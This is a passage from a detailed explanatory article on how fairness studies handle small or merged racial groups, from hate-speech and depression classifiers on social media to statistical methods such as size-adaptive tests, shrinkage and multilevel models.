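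They give four reasons: the two groups would be roughly equal in size, race is hard to infer accurately, a coarse label should contain fewer errors, and a two-group comparison is more convenient across languages. The point about errors is partly right. If Face++ mistakes a Latino user for an Asian one, the merged label is still correct, but merging doesn't fix confusion between Latino and White users.

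Merging was least necessary in English, the largest dataset. It had 64,067 users, of whom 49.5% were non-White, so at least one of the three merged groups must have had more than 10,000 members. In Italian and Polish, even merging was not enough:

| Language | Users | Non-White share | Accuracy of the two-group label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64,067 | 49.5% | 90% |
| Spanish | 4,600 | 45.1% | 82% |
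| Portuguese | 600 | 49.2% | 78% |
| Polish | 86 | 10.5% | 96% |
| Italian | 3,810 | 1.8% | 96% |

The accuracy figures come from 50 users per language, whose photos three crowdworkers had also labelled. Accuracy for Italian was 96%, the highest in the table, but a program that called everyone White would do about as well, since 98% of users were White. The 4% error rate exceeds the non-White share, so everyone in the non-White group could be a White user labelled wrongly.

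Huang and colleagues left race out of the fairness results for Italian and Polish because the groups were so unequal in size. This was reasonable. Non-White users wrote about 1.8% of the 5,671 Italian tweets, or 102, and only 15% of the data went into the test set. The true positive rate for non-White users would have depended on around three hateful tweets.

### The gaps between White and non-White users

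To measure fairness, the team took the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate and added the differences up. With two groups, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so the sum is simply the gap between them. With four groups, the sum would have had four terms, and nobody could have compared it directly with the two-group result. The English gaps were small:

| Classifier | AUC | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate |
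|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 1.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Convolutional network | 0.93 | 0.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Recurrent network | 0.94 | 0.8 points | 6.3 points |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |

BERT, a Google language model that the team adapted to the task, has an AUC close to the 0.5 of random guessing. It looks fairest, but a classifier that can barely recognise hate speech is unlikely to recognise it better in one group than in another.

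In Portuguese, the gap in false positive rate ranged from 0.5 points for logistic regression to 18.6 for BERT. The gaps in true positive rate, between 4.5 and 7.4 points, are weak evidence of a difference between groups. The test set had about 28 hateful tweets per group, so the standard error of the difference could be as high as 13 points.

Because the measure uses absolute differences, it does not show which group was worse off. The published gaps would be the same whether the classifiers wrongly flagged White or non-White users more often, though a reader who knows the work of Davidson and colleagues might assume it was non-White users. Opposite disparities among Black, Latino and Asian users could also have cancelled out.

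### Two studies that disagree about the same words

Huang and colleagues also listed the words that best predicted a user's race in the English data. The slur and the sexist insult from the earlier study were on the list for White users. This contradicts Davidson and colleagues, who found the slur in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned tweets. Huang and colleagues take the contradiction as a sign that inferring race from photos avoids an error caused by inferring it from text.

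The source of the labels probably explains part of the difference. If a language model uses the slur as evidence that a user is Black-aligned, the labeling itself will make Black-aligned users appear to use it more often. But removing this effect should only bring the ratio closer to 1. A ratio below 1 would require White users to use the word more than Black users do, or some other factor.

Merging the non-White groups is one possible explanation. Black users might use the word more than White users, while Asian and Latino users bring the merged group's average below that of White users. At the rates in the earlier study, however, Black users would have to make up less than one fifteenth of the non-White group, even if Asian and Latino users never wrote the word. Such a small share seems unlikely on English-language Twitter.

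The two explanations are more convincing together. Suppose the true ratio between Black and White users is 3 to 1, and the rest of the 15 to 1 ratio comes from circular labels. Merging could then reverse the comparison if Black users made up less than a third of the non-White group, which is quite possible.

Sampling bias or an error in the word lists could also explain this result. The hate speech datasets were often collected by searching for offensive words, so White users who wrote such words were more likely to be included. Huang and colleagues ranked words by mutual information, which measures how well a word separates two groups but not which group uses it more. The paper doesn't explain how it assigned each word to a group, so a mix-up of the two lists is hard to rule out.

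Counting how often the slur appears in each of the four original groups would settle much of this. The team had the labels for those groups and promised to release them along with the merged ones.

### Comments about a group instead of by its members

Some benchmarks avoid inferring an author's race by recording whom a comment mentions instead. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* describes the largest, which comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. Crowdworkers labelled 1.8 million online comments for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, marked which identities were mentioned. Jigsaw chose the list of identities partly so that each would have enough examples, and the paper reports results only for identities with more than 100 short comments.

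Jigsaw's 2019 public competition scored a model's performance on an identity only if that identity had more than 500 examples in the test set. Of the five racial labels in the data (Black, White, Asian, Latino and "other race or ethnicity"), only Black and White met this threshold. A competitor could therefore win with a model that wrongly flagged every comment about Asian people, as long as its overall score didn't fall much.

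*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for how well models perform on unfamiliar data, adapted the same comments and used both omission and merging. Its version has eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. For each identity, it calculates accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments, then scores the model by the lowest of the 16 figures.

A worst-group score is meant to protect small groups, but it covers only the groups on the list. Merging groups can also hide one group's low score. In Jigsaw's data, 10,997 comments mention gay or lesbian people and 2,499 mention transgender people. If these two sets did not overlap and alone formed a merged category, comments about transgender people would make up 15% of its toxic comments. A model could miss nearly all of the toxic comments about transgender people and still have a respectable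 score for the category.

*WILDS* reports no separate score for comments about Jewish people, although Jigsaw's researchers had found that existing models were especially prone to give high toxicity scores to harmless comments about Jewish, Black and gay people.

All these benchmarks cover comments that mention a group, as *WILDS* says explicitly of its own data, while the Twitter studies cover posts that the group's members write. A filter could handle every mention of Asian people correctly and still delete too many posts by Asian users.

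### Twitter's own audit

Twitter had far more data about its users than outside researchers did, but it also had no record of their race when it audited its home timeline for racial bias. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) compared US counties instead. The audit examined how widely the platform's ranking algorithm showed people's tweets, not moderation.

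The team assigned tens of millions of users to the county where they logged in most often. They called a user "amplified" if the user's tweets were seen more often than the national median, after adjusting for the number of tweets and followers. They then tested whether the share of amplified users in a county rose or fell with the Black or White share of its population.

| Population group | Change in amplified users for each 10-point rise in the group's share | 95% interval |
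|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.5 points | +0.3 to +0.7 |
| White | −1.5 points | −1.6 to −1.3 |

These figures give more weight to counties with more Twitter users. The paper's introduction reports that the association with the Black population was not significant, but the interval excludes zero. Either way, the associations are small, and they do not show how the algorithm treated individual users, because the amplified users in a county with a large Black population might all be White.

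Missing data was also related to counties' racial makeup. The team could not match any users to 120 counties, and 90 of these were in the half of counties with the larger Black population shares.

Belli and colleagues analysed only the Black and White populations, although the census file covers the other groups. They published their county data so that others could extend the work, but the smallest groups would be difficult to add. For example, a regression for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders would depend heavily on the few counties of Hawaii, so it could not separate the effect of belonging to this group from the effect of living in Hawaii.

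### Inference with GPT-5

By 2025, researchers could use a general-purpose model to guess a user's race instead of training a special one. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the profiles of 263 American X users and asked it to reason step by step about each user's age, gender and race. The choices for race were White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "Other", and the model could answer "unknown" if it had too little evidence.

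| Information given | Accuracy for race | Macro-F1 for race |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 69% | 0.59 |
| Names, description and three tweets | 80% | 0.72 |
| The same with a profile photo | 85% | 0.79 |

The last row comes from GPT-4o, an older model, because the team could not send images to GPT-5. Macro-F1 averages the five groups' F1 scores with equal weight. It is lower than the accuracy in every row, which suggests the models did worse on the smaller groups.

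The 85% accuracy is not directly comparable with the 53% that Wood-Doughty and colleagues reached in their balanced test, because the two tests differ in difficulty. The earlier test used the race that people had reported in a survey. In the later one, annotators decided each user's race mainly from selfies, and the researchers replaced users when the evidence was unclear. The later test therefore left out the people whom a model would be most likely to get wrong, and it measured agreement with other people's impressions. That measure suits some purposes, such as studying whether human moderators treat users differently because of how they look, but it is a poor guide to how people identify themselves.

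The data include only 28 Asian users and 25 in "Other", so correctly identifying one more Asian user would raise the share identified by 3.6 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report that "Other" remained hard to classify even with a photo, which they attribute to the group's diversity. A more capable model may well guess better, but its answers still couldn't distinguish a Native American user from a Pacific Islander, because both would have to go under "Other".

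## Depression studies on social media

Computer scientists had been training models to detect depression from people's posts since about 2013, usually without knowing anyone's race. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) labelled the users in two existing Twitter datasets with the four-group race program that Wood-Doughty and colleagues had built. They then tested whether depression classifiers worked equally well for different groups, which by their account nobody had done before.

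### Two datasets with few Asian, Black or Hispanic users

Both datasets pair Twitter users who had announced a depression diagnosis with control users of similar age and gender, as estimated by a program. The diagnosed users were found by searching for such announcements and then reading the matches to remove false ones. CLPsych has 475 users with depression and 475 controls, and Multitask has 1,400 of each. A follow-up, *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2021), reports that only 110 people appear in both, so the datasets are nearly separate tests.

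Aguirre and colleagues kept only users whose race and gender the programs inferred with more than 95% confidence. To judge whether the data were representative, they combined the makeup of Twitter's US users with depression rates from national surveys. Both datasets had too many White users and far too few Hispanic ones, and CLPsych's training data had no Hispanic men.

The researchers merged Asian, Black and Hispanic users into "people of color", but warned that the merged group was "still small and limits the reliability" of their analysis. Merging also could not make up for missing data in CLPsych, where a score for "men of colour" comes from a classifier trained on data with no Hispanic men.

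### The worst-served group changes

The team trained a logistic regression on each dataset, using the words and topics in each user's tweets. They then calculated an F1 score for each combination of gender and race:

| Group | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers "perform worse on people of color in general", but the table only partly supports this. The lowest score in each dataset, by a wide margin, is for a group of colour (women in CLPsych and men in Multitask). However, women of colour in Multitask have the highest score in the table, and men of colour in CLPsych score slightly higher than White men.

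Chance could produce this pattern fairly easily. If all four groups were equally likely to come last, a group of colour would come last in both datasets one time in four. The real probability is higher, because small groups have noisy scores, which are often extreme. It is safer to say that each classifier did very badly for one small group, and that the data don't show which group would do worst next time.

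Merging the groups makes the reversal harder to explain. The F1 score equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A merged F1 score is therefore a weighted average of the merged groups' scores, like a merged rate. The 0.45 for men of colour in Multitask means that at least one of the merged groups scored 0.45 or lower, while another may have scored as high as White men. The mix of groups also probably differed between the datasets, since Black users were scarcer in Multitask. "Women of colour" might be mostly Black in one dataset and mostly Asian in the other.

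Another possible cause is that the share of users with depression differs between groups. A classifier that flags everyone has an F1 score of 0.33 if 20% of the group has depression, 0.67 if 50% does, and 0.89 if 80% does. Half the users in each full dataset have depression, but controls were matched by age and gender, not race, so the share could vary widely between racial groups. This may explain some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.45.

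The study's two fairness metrics compare error rates, which do not depend on that share in the same way. Each metric is the average difference over the six pairs of groups. The equalized odds difference, which the paper calls "equal odds", was 0.21 in CLPsych and 0.13 in Multitask. "Equal opportunity" was 0.25 in CLPsych and 0.18 in Multitask. The paper describes equal opportunity as comparing false positive rates, but the usual definition compares true positive rates, so it is unclear which errors the equal opportunity figures cover.

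### What the narrow intervals measure

The low scores are 0.41 ± 0.013 for women of colour in CLPsych and 0.45 ± 0.016 for men of colour in Multitask. These published 95% intervals would seem to rule out chance.

To calculate these intervals, Aguirre and colleagues drew a random sample of training users with replacement, trained a classifier on it, scored the classifier on every group, and repeated this 100 times. The intervals therefore reflect how much the average score depends on which users the classifier was trained on, but not on which users it was tested on. A group's interval can be narrow even when the group has too few test users to show how well the classifier would work for its other members.

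The results table does not give the number of test users in each group. Suppose a group had 20, of whom ten had depression, and the classifier found four of the ten and wrongly flagged five others. Its F1 score would be 0.42, and finding one more of the ten would raise it to 0.50. With 20 test users, the standard error is about 0.14, so a 95% interval would extend roughly 0.28 in each direction, about 20 times as far as the published interval.

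An analyst can measure this second kind of uncertainty by keeping the classifier fixed and resampling the test users. To estimate how a newly trained classifier would perform on new people, the analyst should resample both the training and test sets in every round and report the range of the individual scores. Even this fails when a group has almost no positive cases. The interviews used by Junias and colleagues, for example, included only three depressed Hispanic participants.

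Intervals for an average also shrink as the number of repetitions grows. With 10,000 repetitions instead of 100, the study's intervals would be a tenth as wide, even though nobody new had been tested. The interval of ± 0.035 for men of colour in CLPsych implies that the scores of individual classifiers had a standard deviation of about 0.18, so one training sample might have given these men a score of 0.6 and the next 0.9. The study's significance tests have the same weakness because they treat the 100 scores as the data.

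### More data and better-balanced data

Aguirre and colleagues next looked for the cause of the gaps. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on equal numbers of users from each group and gradually increased the numbers. Scores rose for every group, and they kept rising for the small groups even after the researchers had run out of new members and could add only people from other groups. So training on White users did improve the classifiers' scores for people of colour.

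However, error rates were still higher for people of colour when the numbers were equal. The researchers infer that something besides the amount of data causes the gap. They may be right, but the merged label weakens the inference. A sample of 30 women of colour might include 15 Black, ten Asian and five Hispanic women, whereas 30 White women all belong to one group. If depression shows up differently in each group's language, the classifier still has less data on each of the merged groups than on White women.

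The second experiment changed the balance of the Multitask training data. The researchers tried two targets because national surveys have produced different results. One from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found no significant racial differences in depression, while another found it 1.25 times as common among White Americans as among the other three groups. The two targets gave almost the same scores. The researchers also tried equal numbers from all four groups.

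| | Original data | Matched to CDC survey | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Equal odds difference | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Aguirre and colleagues report that equal numbers brought a "considerable improvement" on both fairness metrics. That is true of equal opportunity, but the change in equal odds is smaller than its margin of error. With equal numbers, the score for men of colour rose by only 0.03, while the scores for White men and women fell by 0.15, so the gap narrowed mainly because the classifier got worse for everyone else. Matching the CDC survey raised the score for men of colour more and lowered the other groups' scores less.

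### The case for publishing anyway

Aguirre and colleagues knew their data could not settle the question. They argued that waiting was not a neutral choice, because companies were already selling software that monitors people's mental health online, and dashboards built on similar methods were reaching patients and clinicians. They preferred an analysis "with acknowledged limitations" to none, and hoped others would improve on it.

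Splitting the merged group by gender exposed a reversal between the datasets. A single score for all people of colour would have hidden it and given readers no reason to doubt a general pattern. One version of the abstract says that performance "systematically differs" for underrepresented groups, but the results support only "differs", the wording in the conference's record of the paper by Aguirre and colleagues.

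The follow-up by Aguirre and Dredze helps explain what went wrong for men of colour, the smallest group in Multitask. They used a topic model, which sorts words that tend to occur together into topics, to compare users with depression to controls. In the other three groups, a topic about mental health was more common among users with depression. Among men of colour, that topic was not more common, but topics about the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer were. Misclassified users accounted for 95% of the One Direction topic among men of colour, compared with 9% among White women. A few fans could produce such a result in a group this small.

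Aguirre and Dredze conclude that the depressed men of colour in the data do not represent depressed men of colour in general. They also found Arabic and African American English among control users whom the program had labelled White women, which they take as a sign that some race labels were wrong. If they are right, some members of the missing groups were in the data but mislabelled.

### A matched sample of Black and White Facebook users

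*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) avoided both problems by recruiting people and asking them their race. Participants also shared their Facebook posts and answered the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question measure of depression severity.

Rai and colleagues started with a sample of 2,179 Americans, all Black or White. Removing those who had written fewer than 300 words left 2,121, including 438 Black participants. They then dropped eight people who had marked their gender as "others" and matched Black and White participants by gender and age band. The final sample had 868 people, 434 of each race.

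Matching ruled out age and gender differences as explanations for the results. It meant discarding about 1,250 White participants, but keeping them all would have reduced the standard error of a simple difference by only about a fifth.

Earlier research repeatedly found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai and colleagues found this among White participants but not among Black participants, who used these words more overall whether or not they were depressed. Black participants' usage varied about as much as White participants' usage, so a lack of variation does not explain why it was not associated with depression. Five of 23 topics expressing negative emotions, such as worthlessness and self-criticism, were also associated with depression only in White participants.

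The team then trained models to predict severity and measured the correlation between predicted and reported scores:

| Training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on White participants was tested on 434 White and 434 Black participants. The 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.47 for the White participants and 0.04 to 0.22 for the Black participants. These intervals do not overlap, and unlike those in the Twitter study, they reflect the number of people tested.

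### Objections to the Facebook study

Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, finds it odd that the model trained on Black participants did better on White ones, since models usually do best on people similar to those in their training data. Wang argues that nobody can identify the cause without the sizes of the training and test sets, which the study omits. The published p-values, however, are consistent with a test on about 434 people per race. At that size, the difference between 0.20 and 0.13 is only 1.2 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

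Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language. Wang's other, stronger objection is that their most advanced model used BERT without adjusting it to the task, and a better model might have found signals it missed. Rai gave Penn Medicine two more possible explanations: models may need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' posts, and stigma may keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media.

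De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, also notes that people who expect prejudice may keep their distress out of public posts and express it in private messages or therapy. De Freitas adds that Black Americans differ widely in education, income, family structure and cultural identity. A sample of 434 Black participants is large enough for a reliable average, but that average can still hide differences between, say, Haitian immigrants and people whose families have lived in Georgia for centuries.

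### What two groups cannot show about a third

The Facebook study partly explains a result from Twitter. Aguirre and colleagues had found no link between first-person pronouns and depression among people of colour in the CLPsych dataset, or among men of colour in the Multitask dataset. In the Facebook study, Rai and colleagues found no link among Black participants, one of the groups merged into "people of colour". This doesn't show that the link is absent among Asian and Hispanic users. It might be as strong for them as for White users, but hidden in the merged result by the inclusion of Black users and the small sample.

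A study of two groups also cannot show which of them is unusual. The pronoun marker may work for most Americans and fail for Black Americans, or it may work only for White Americans. A clinic with many Hispanic patients would need to know which is true, but reanalysing these data could not answer the question. Researchers who omit a group from a results table can restore it later if they have kept the records, but this study did not recruit other groups, so it has no records of them. Rai and colleagues list this among the study's weaknesses and call for research on other groups.

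### Small groups in studies of language models

Most recent work uses language models. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 148 predicted depressive disorders, and most relied on social media posts. Although 164 mentioned some issue of bias or clinical usefulness, only 41 discussed such issues at three or more of the five stages of building a system.

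Merging is still common. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, had five language models screen transcripts of 555 interviews for mental disorders. Since 78% of the participants were White and the other groups were small, the researchers compared White with "Non-White" participants. They describe the racial differences as modest and inconsistent, which fits the results for post-traumatic stress disorder but not those for anxiety:

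| Model | Anxiety accuracy, White | Anxiety accuracy, Non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.69 | 0.56 |

With about 120 non-White participants, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so the gap is about three standard errors for DeepSeek and about 2.6 for GPT-5 Mini. These are the largest gaps in 20 comparisons, so they are only suggestive. Accuracy also depends on how common anxiety was in each group. Even if the gaps are real, the merged category cannot show whether the models did worse for all non-White participants or very badly for one group.

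*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a study of clinical notes, instead kept even very small racial groups separate. One of its test sets had one Asian and two Black participants. The researchers called the analysis exploratory and ruled out strong conclusions about fairness. This is honest, but the score for the Asian group in that test set describes only one person's notes.

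In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents, who came from a larger study that aimed to include many Black teenagers. Of the 237 adolescents who answered the larger study's questionnaires, 124 were Black, 80 were White and only two were Asian. Targeted recruitment can therefore make one group large enough to compare while another remains too small. The participant table lists "Other" (seven people), "Refused" (one) and missing answers (six) separately.

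Other researchers leave race out of the comparison. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* covers depression data in English, Spanish and Dutch, and its stated aim is to examine bias by age and gender.

Researchers can also avoid small groups by changing the text instead of finding more people. *HALF* (2025) describes a test that removes demographic clues from social media posts about suicide risk, then inserts every combination of gender, ethnicity and age group. This gives 18 versions of each post, so each ethnicity on the list has the same number of test cases. According to *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), Bouguettaya and colleagues found bias with a similar approach. They gave four language models psychiatric case descriptions that left race out, implied it or stated it. The diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but the recommended treatment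 often changed when the patient was African American.

Such tests measure how a model's output changes when the text states someone's race. They cannot detect the problem that Rai and colleagues found, because adding the word "Black" to a White user's post doesn't change its pronouns or how it expresses distress. A model could produce the same output for all 18 versions and still miss depression in posts by Black people.

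Simulating patients with a model doesn't solve this either. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared simulated patients with known figures for the real population. In two of three racial comparisons, the simulation did not reproduce the real disparity.

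## Methods that keep small groups separate

Analysts can still report a group separately when it includes only three depressed Hispanic participants in a study, or five ill people from group C in a test of a screening tool, but they need a way to avoid mistaking noise for unfairness. They can use a test that accounts for the group's size, a formula that pulls a noisy rate towards a more reliable one, or a statistical model that uses data from similar groups. They can also find more records.

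### A test that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* gives a procedure for deciding whether a system treats a group differently from everyone else. The procedure is mainly for selection rates but also works for true positive rates. The analyst starts with four counts, which for the invented screening tool are three ill people caught and two missed in group C, and 836 caught and 244 missed outside it. Group C's true positive rate is 60%, 17 points below the 77% for everyone else.

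If all four counts are at least 30, the analyst uses a large-sample test and finds a violation if the standard 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The variance of the difference is the sum of p(1 − p)/n for the two sides of the comparison.

If any count is below 30, the analyst uses a Bayesian test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible value is before anyone looks at the data, and then updates it. The default prior here treats every possible set of four probabilities as equally plausible. The steps are:

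1. Add 1 to each count, which for group C gives 4, 3, 837 and 245.
2. Draw four random probabilities that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution with those numbers. The draws vary more when the numbers are small.
3. Calculate the two true positive rates from the draw, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

For group C, this interval runs from −55 to +11 points. It contains zero, so the test finds no violation.

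The two methods disagree most for tiny groups. The table shows the gap in predicted high incomes between four groups in the Adult census data and everyone else:

| Group | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "Other" race | 2 | −20 to −19 points | −19 to +49 points |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27 to +4 | −18 to +18 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18 to −12 | −17 to −12 |
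| Black people | 1,522 | −13 to −10 | −13 to −10 |

The model did not predict a high income for either of the two girls, which makes the large-sample and bootstrap intervals far too narrow. The Bayesian interval is much wider, but with only two people it depends heavily on the prior. A prior based on the training data lowered its upper end from 49 points to 1.

The choice of cut-off had little effect on the number of violations found. Across all groups and 20 random splits of the Adult data, the procedure found 1,097 violations with a cut-off of 30, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with any cut-off tested from 10 to 1,000. An analyst could therefore use the Bayesian test for every group. This cut-off only changes which formula is applied to a group, unlike the popular rule that merges groups with fewer than 30 records.

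### The resolution limit

Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. The resolution limit is the smallest group in which a given disparity can be detected. Suppose a lender rejects half of all applicants. In a group of ten, it would have to reject at least nine for the test to find that the group was worse off. The minimum is eight if the lender rejects 40% of all applicants and six if it rejects 30%.

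When rejections are common, the limit rises steeply. If the lender rejects all n members of a group, the lower end of the Bayesian interval for the group's rejection rate is 0.025^(1/(n + 1)). If the lender rejects 90% of everyone else, n must be at least 35 for this lower end to exceed 90%. In a smaller group, even rejecting every member would not count as evidence of unfair treatment. Ferrara (2026) calls this range of group sizes the "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

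Group C has five ill people, so the test would show that the tool served them worse only if the tool had caught one or none of them. The test could never show that the tool served them better, because even if the tool had caught all five, the interval for their rate would start at 54%, below everyone else's 77%.

A group above the limit may still be too small for a useful test. If the lender's true rejection rate is 80% for the group of ten and 50% for everyone else, the chance that it rejects nine or more of the ten is only 38%. An analyst planning a study therefore needs a power calculation as well.

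The paper also compares the test with a simpler rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the simpler rule flagged about half of the 20 splits the researchers tried, while the test found no violation in any of them. Consistent results are better than results that depend on the split, but a test with little chance of detecting a violation would also be consistent.

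### Ignoring weakly supported gaps during training

A follow-up, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), turns these intervals into a score called the "significant excess". This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. In the table, White women over 65 have an excess of about 12 points, and the two girls have none. Averaging the excess over all groups gives one number for comparing models.

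The follow-up also describes a training rule, SAFER, that penalises well-supported gaps and mostly ignores the rest. SAFER uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two separate rates fit the data with how well one common rate does. It uses this ratio instead of the intervals because a standard error is unstable in a tiny group, and a model could reduce its penalty by making the standard error larger.

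The experiments compared SAFER with an ordinary penalty on all gaps, using only versions that at least halved the average excess in true positive rates. On the Adult data, SAFER had a log loss of 0.383 and the ordinary penalty 0.411 (lower is better). On German Credit, where almost no gap was statistically supported, the two were nearly equal, at 0.535 and 0.536. But removing SAFER's evidence threshold on German Credit and applying a strong penalty raised log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, the score of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance.

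This keeps a model from fitting noise, but it also means that SAFER does almost nothing to reduce a small group's real gap when there is too little data to support it, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The 228 groups in its Adult experiment averaged about five actual positives each in the training data, so many real gaps could have gone uncorrected.

### The shrinkage formula

A test leaves the group's rate as it is. Shrinkage changes it, by pulling it towards a common value:

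shrunk rate = n/(n + λ) × the group's own rate + λ/(n + λ) × the common rate

Here n is the group's effective denominator and λ sets the strength of the pull. The effect is the same as adding λ imaginary records that have the common rate. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use this weight in a new fairness metric. Suppose a tool catches 60% of the ill people in a group, the common rate is 80% and λ is 100:

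| Ill people in the group | Weight on own rate | Shrunk rate | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 78.2% | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 0.50 | 70.0% | 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 61.8% | 18.2 points |

All three groups have the same observed gap of 20 points, but after shrinkage the smallest group's gap has almost disappeared.

An analyst who knows how much groups usually differ can use that to choose λ. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, derive the weight on a group's own rate from a model in which the groups' true rates vary around a common mean with variance τ², and each observed rate adds noise with variance σ²/n. The best weight is then τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), which equals n/(n + λ) with λ = σ²/τ². For rates near 80%, σ² is 0.16, so a λ of 100 implies that true rates typically differ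 from the mean by 4 percentage points. If they typically differ by 8 points, λ should be 25.

Analysts can also estimate τ² from the data, an approach known as empirical Bayes. They subtract the expected noise from the observed variance, as Lum and colleagues do, but give larger groups more weight. For the invented tool this gives a τ of about 6.7 points and a λ of about 39:

| Group | Ill people | Observed rate | Shrunk rate |
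|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80% | 79.7% |
| B | 280 | 70% | 70.5% |
| C | 5 | 60% | 72.7% |

The max–min gap falls from 20 points to 9, and group B replaces group C as the worst-served group. This is a sensible reading of the table because there is so little evidence about group C.

The interval for group C also narrows, from 23–88% to 60–85%. Nearly all of the added precision comes from assuming that group C resembles the other groups about as much as they resemble each other. This example has only two other groups, so the estimate of τ is very uncertain.

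### Shrinkage when a small group really is treated worse

Suppose λ is 100 and the common rate is 80%. The next table compares the typical error of the separate and shrunk estimates for a group whose true rate is also 80%, and for one whose true rate is 60%:

| Ill people | True rate 80%: separate | True rate 80%: shrunk | True rate 60%: separate | True rate 60%: shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 1.1 points | 15.5 points | 18.2 points |
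| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Shrinkage greatly improves the estimate for a small group that the tool treats like everyone else. For a group that the tool treats worse, shrinkage increases the error at every group size. With ten ill people, the increase is modest because the separate estimate was already so poor. However, the separate estimate can be too high or too low, while the shrunk estimate almost always makes the tool look fairer than it is.

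Using the same method as for the break-even rule for merging, shrinkage improves a group's estimate only if

d² < 2τ² + σ²/n

where d is the distance between the group's true rate and the common rate. With τ at 4 points, the limit is about 14 points for a group of ten and 7 points for a group of 100. Most groups fall within the limit if τ is right, so shrinkage reduces the average error across groups. The groups outside it are the ones a fairness analysis most needs to find.

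Popoola and Sheppard measured how stable a model's explanations of its decisions are when the input changes slightly, with 1 meaning perfectly stable. In a recidivism dataset, the smallest of four groups by race and gender scored 0.65, while the others scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Shrinkage pulled the low score towards the average, which they take as evidence that the method works. But the formula would have done the same if the explanations for that group really were less stable, and a larger sample from the group would be needed to tell whether they are.

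### Multilevel models

Simple shrinkage pulls every group's estimate towards the same value. If groups share characteristics, a multilevel model can provide a better target for each one. It uses individual records to estimate an overall level and an effect for each race, each gender and each combination of the two. The estimate for a small group such as Native American women then also uses data from Native American men and from women of other races.

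The model assumes that effects of the same kind come from a common distribution, and it estimates its spread along with the effects. If races differ little in the data, the model pulls the race effects strongly towards zero. In a Bayesian version, the analyst also sets priors for the spreads and gets an interval for every group.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applies Bayesian multilevel models to people's ratings of whether chatbot conversations are safe. The models suit this data because they can include an effect for each rater. If four raters from a small group each judged 300 conversations, an analyst who treated the 1,200 ratings as independent would be far too confident about the group, because the ratings reflect the views of only four people.

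In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), Foulds and colleagues used a Bayesian model of the counts in each group, based on the same Dirichlet distribution as the size-adaptive test. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, their method differs from that test because it still uses a fixed threshold to decide which groups are treated unfairly.

### Structured regression

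Herlihy and colleagues borrow information across groups without a full Bayesian model. Their method needs each group's rate, size and characteristics. It can also use other facts that might explain a difference, such as how often the patients in each group had been in hospital.

The analyst first calculates every group's separate rate and estimates its variance as σ²/n, with the same σ² for all groups. A linear regression then predicts the rates from indicators for each race, age band and gender, plus one indicator for each exact combination. The regression minimises

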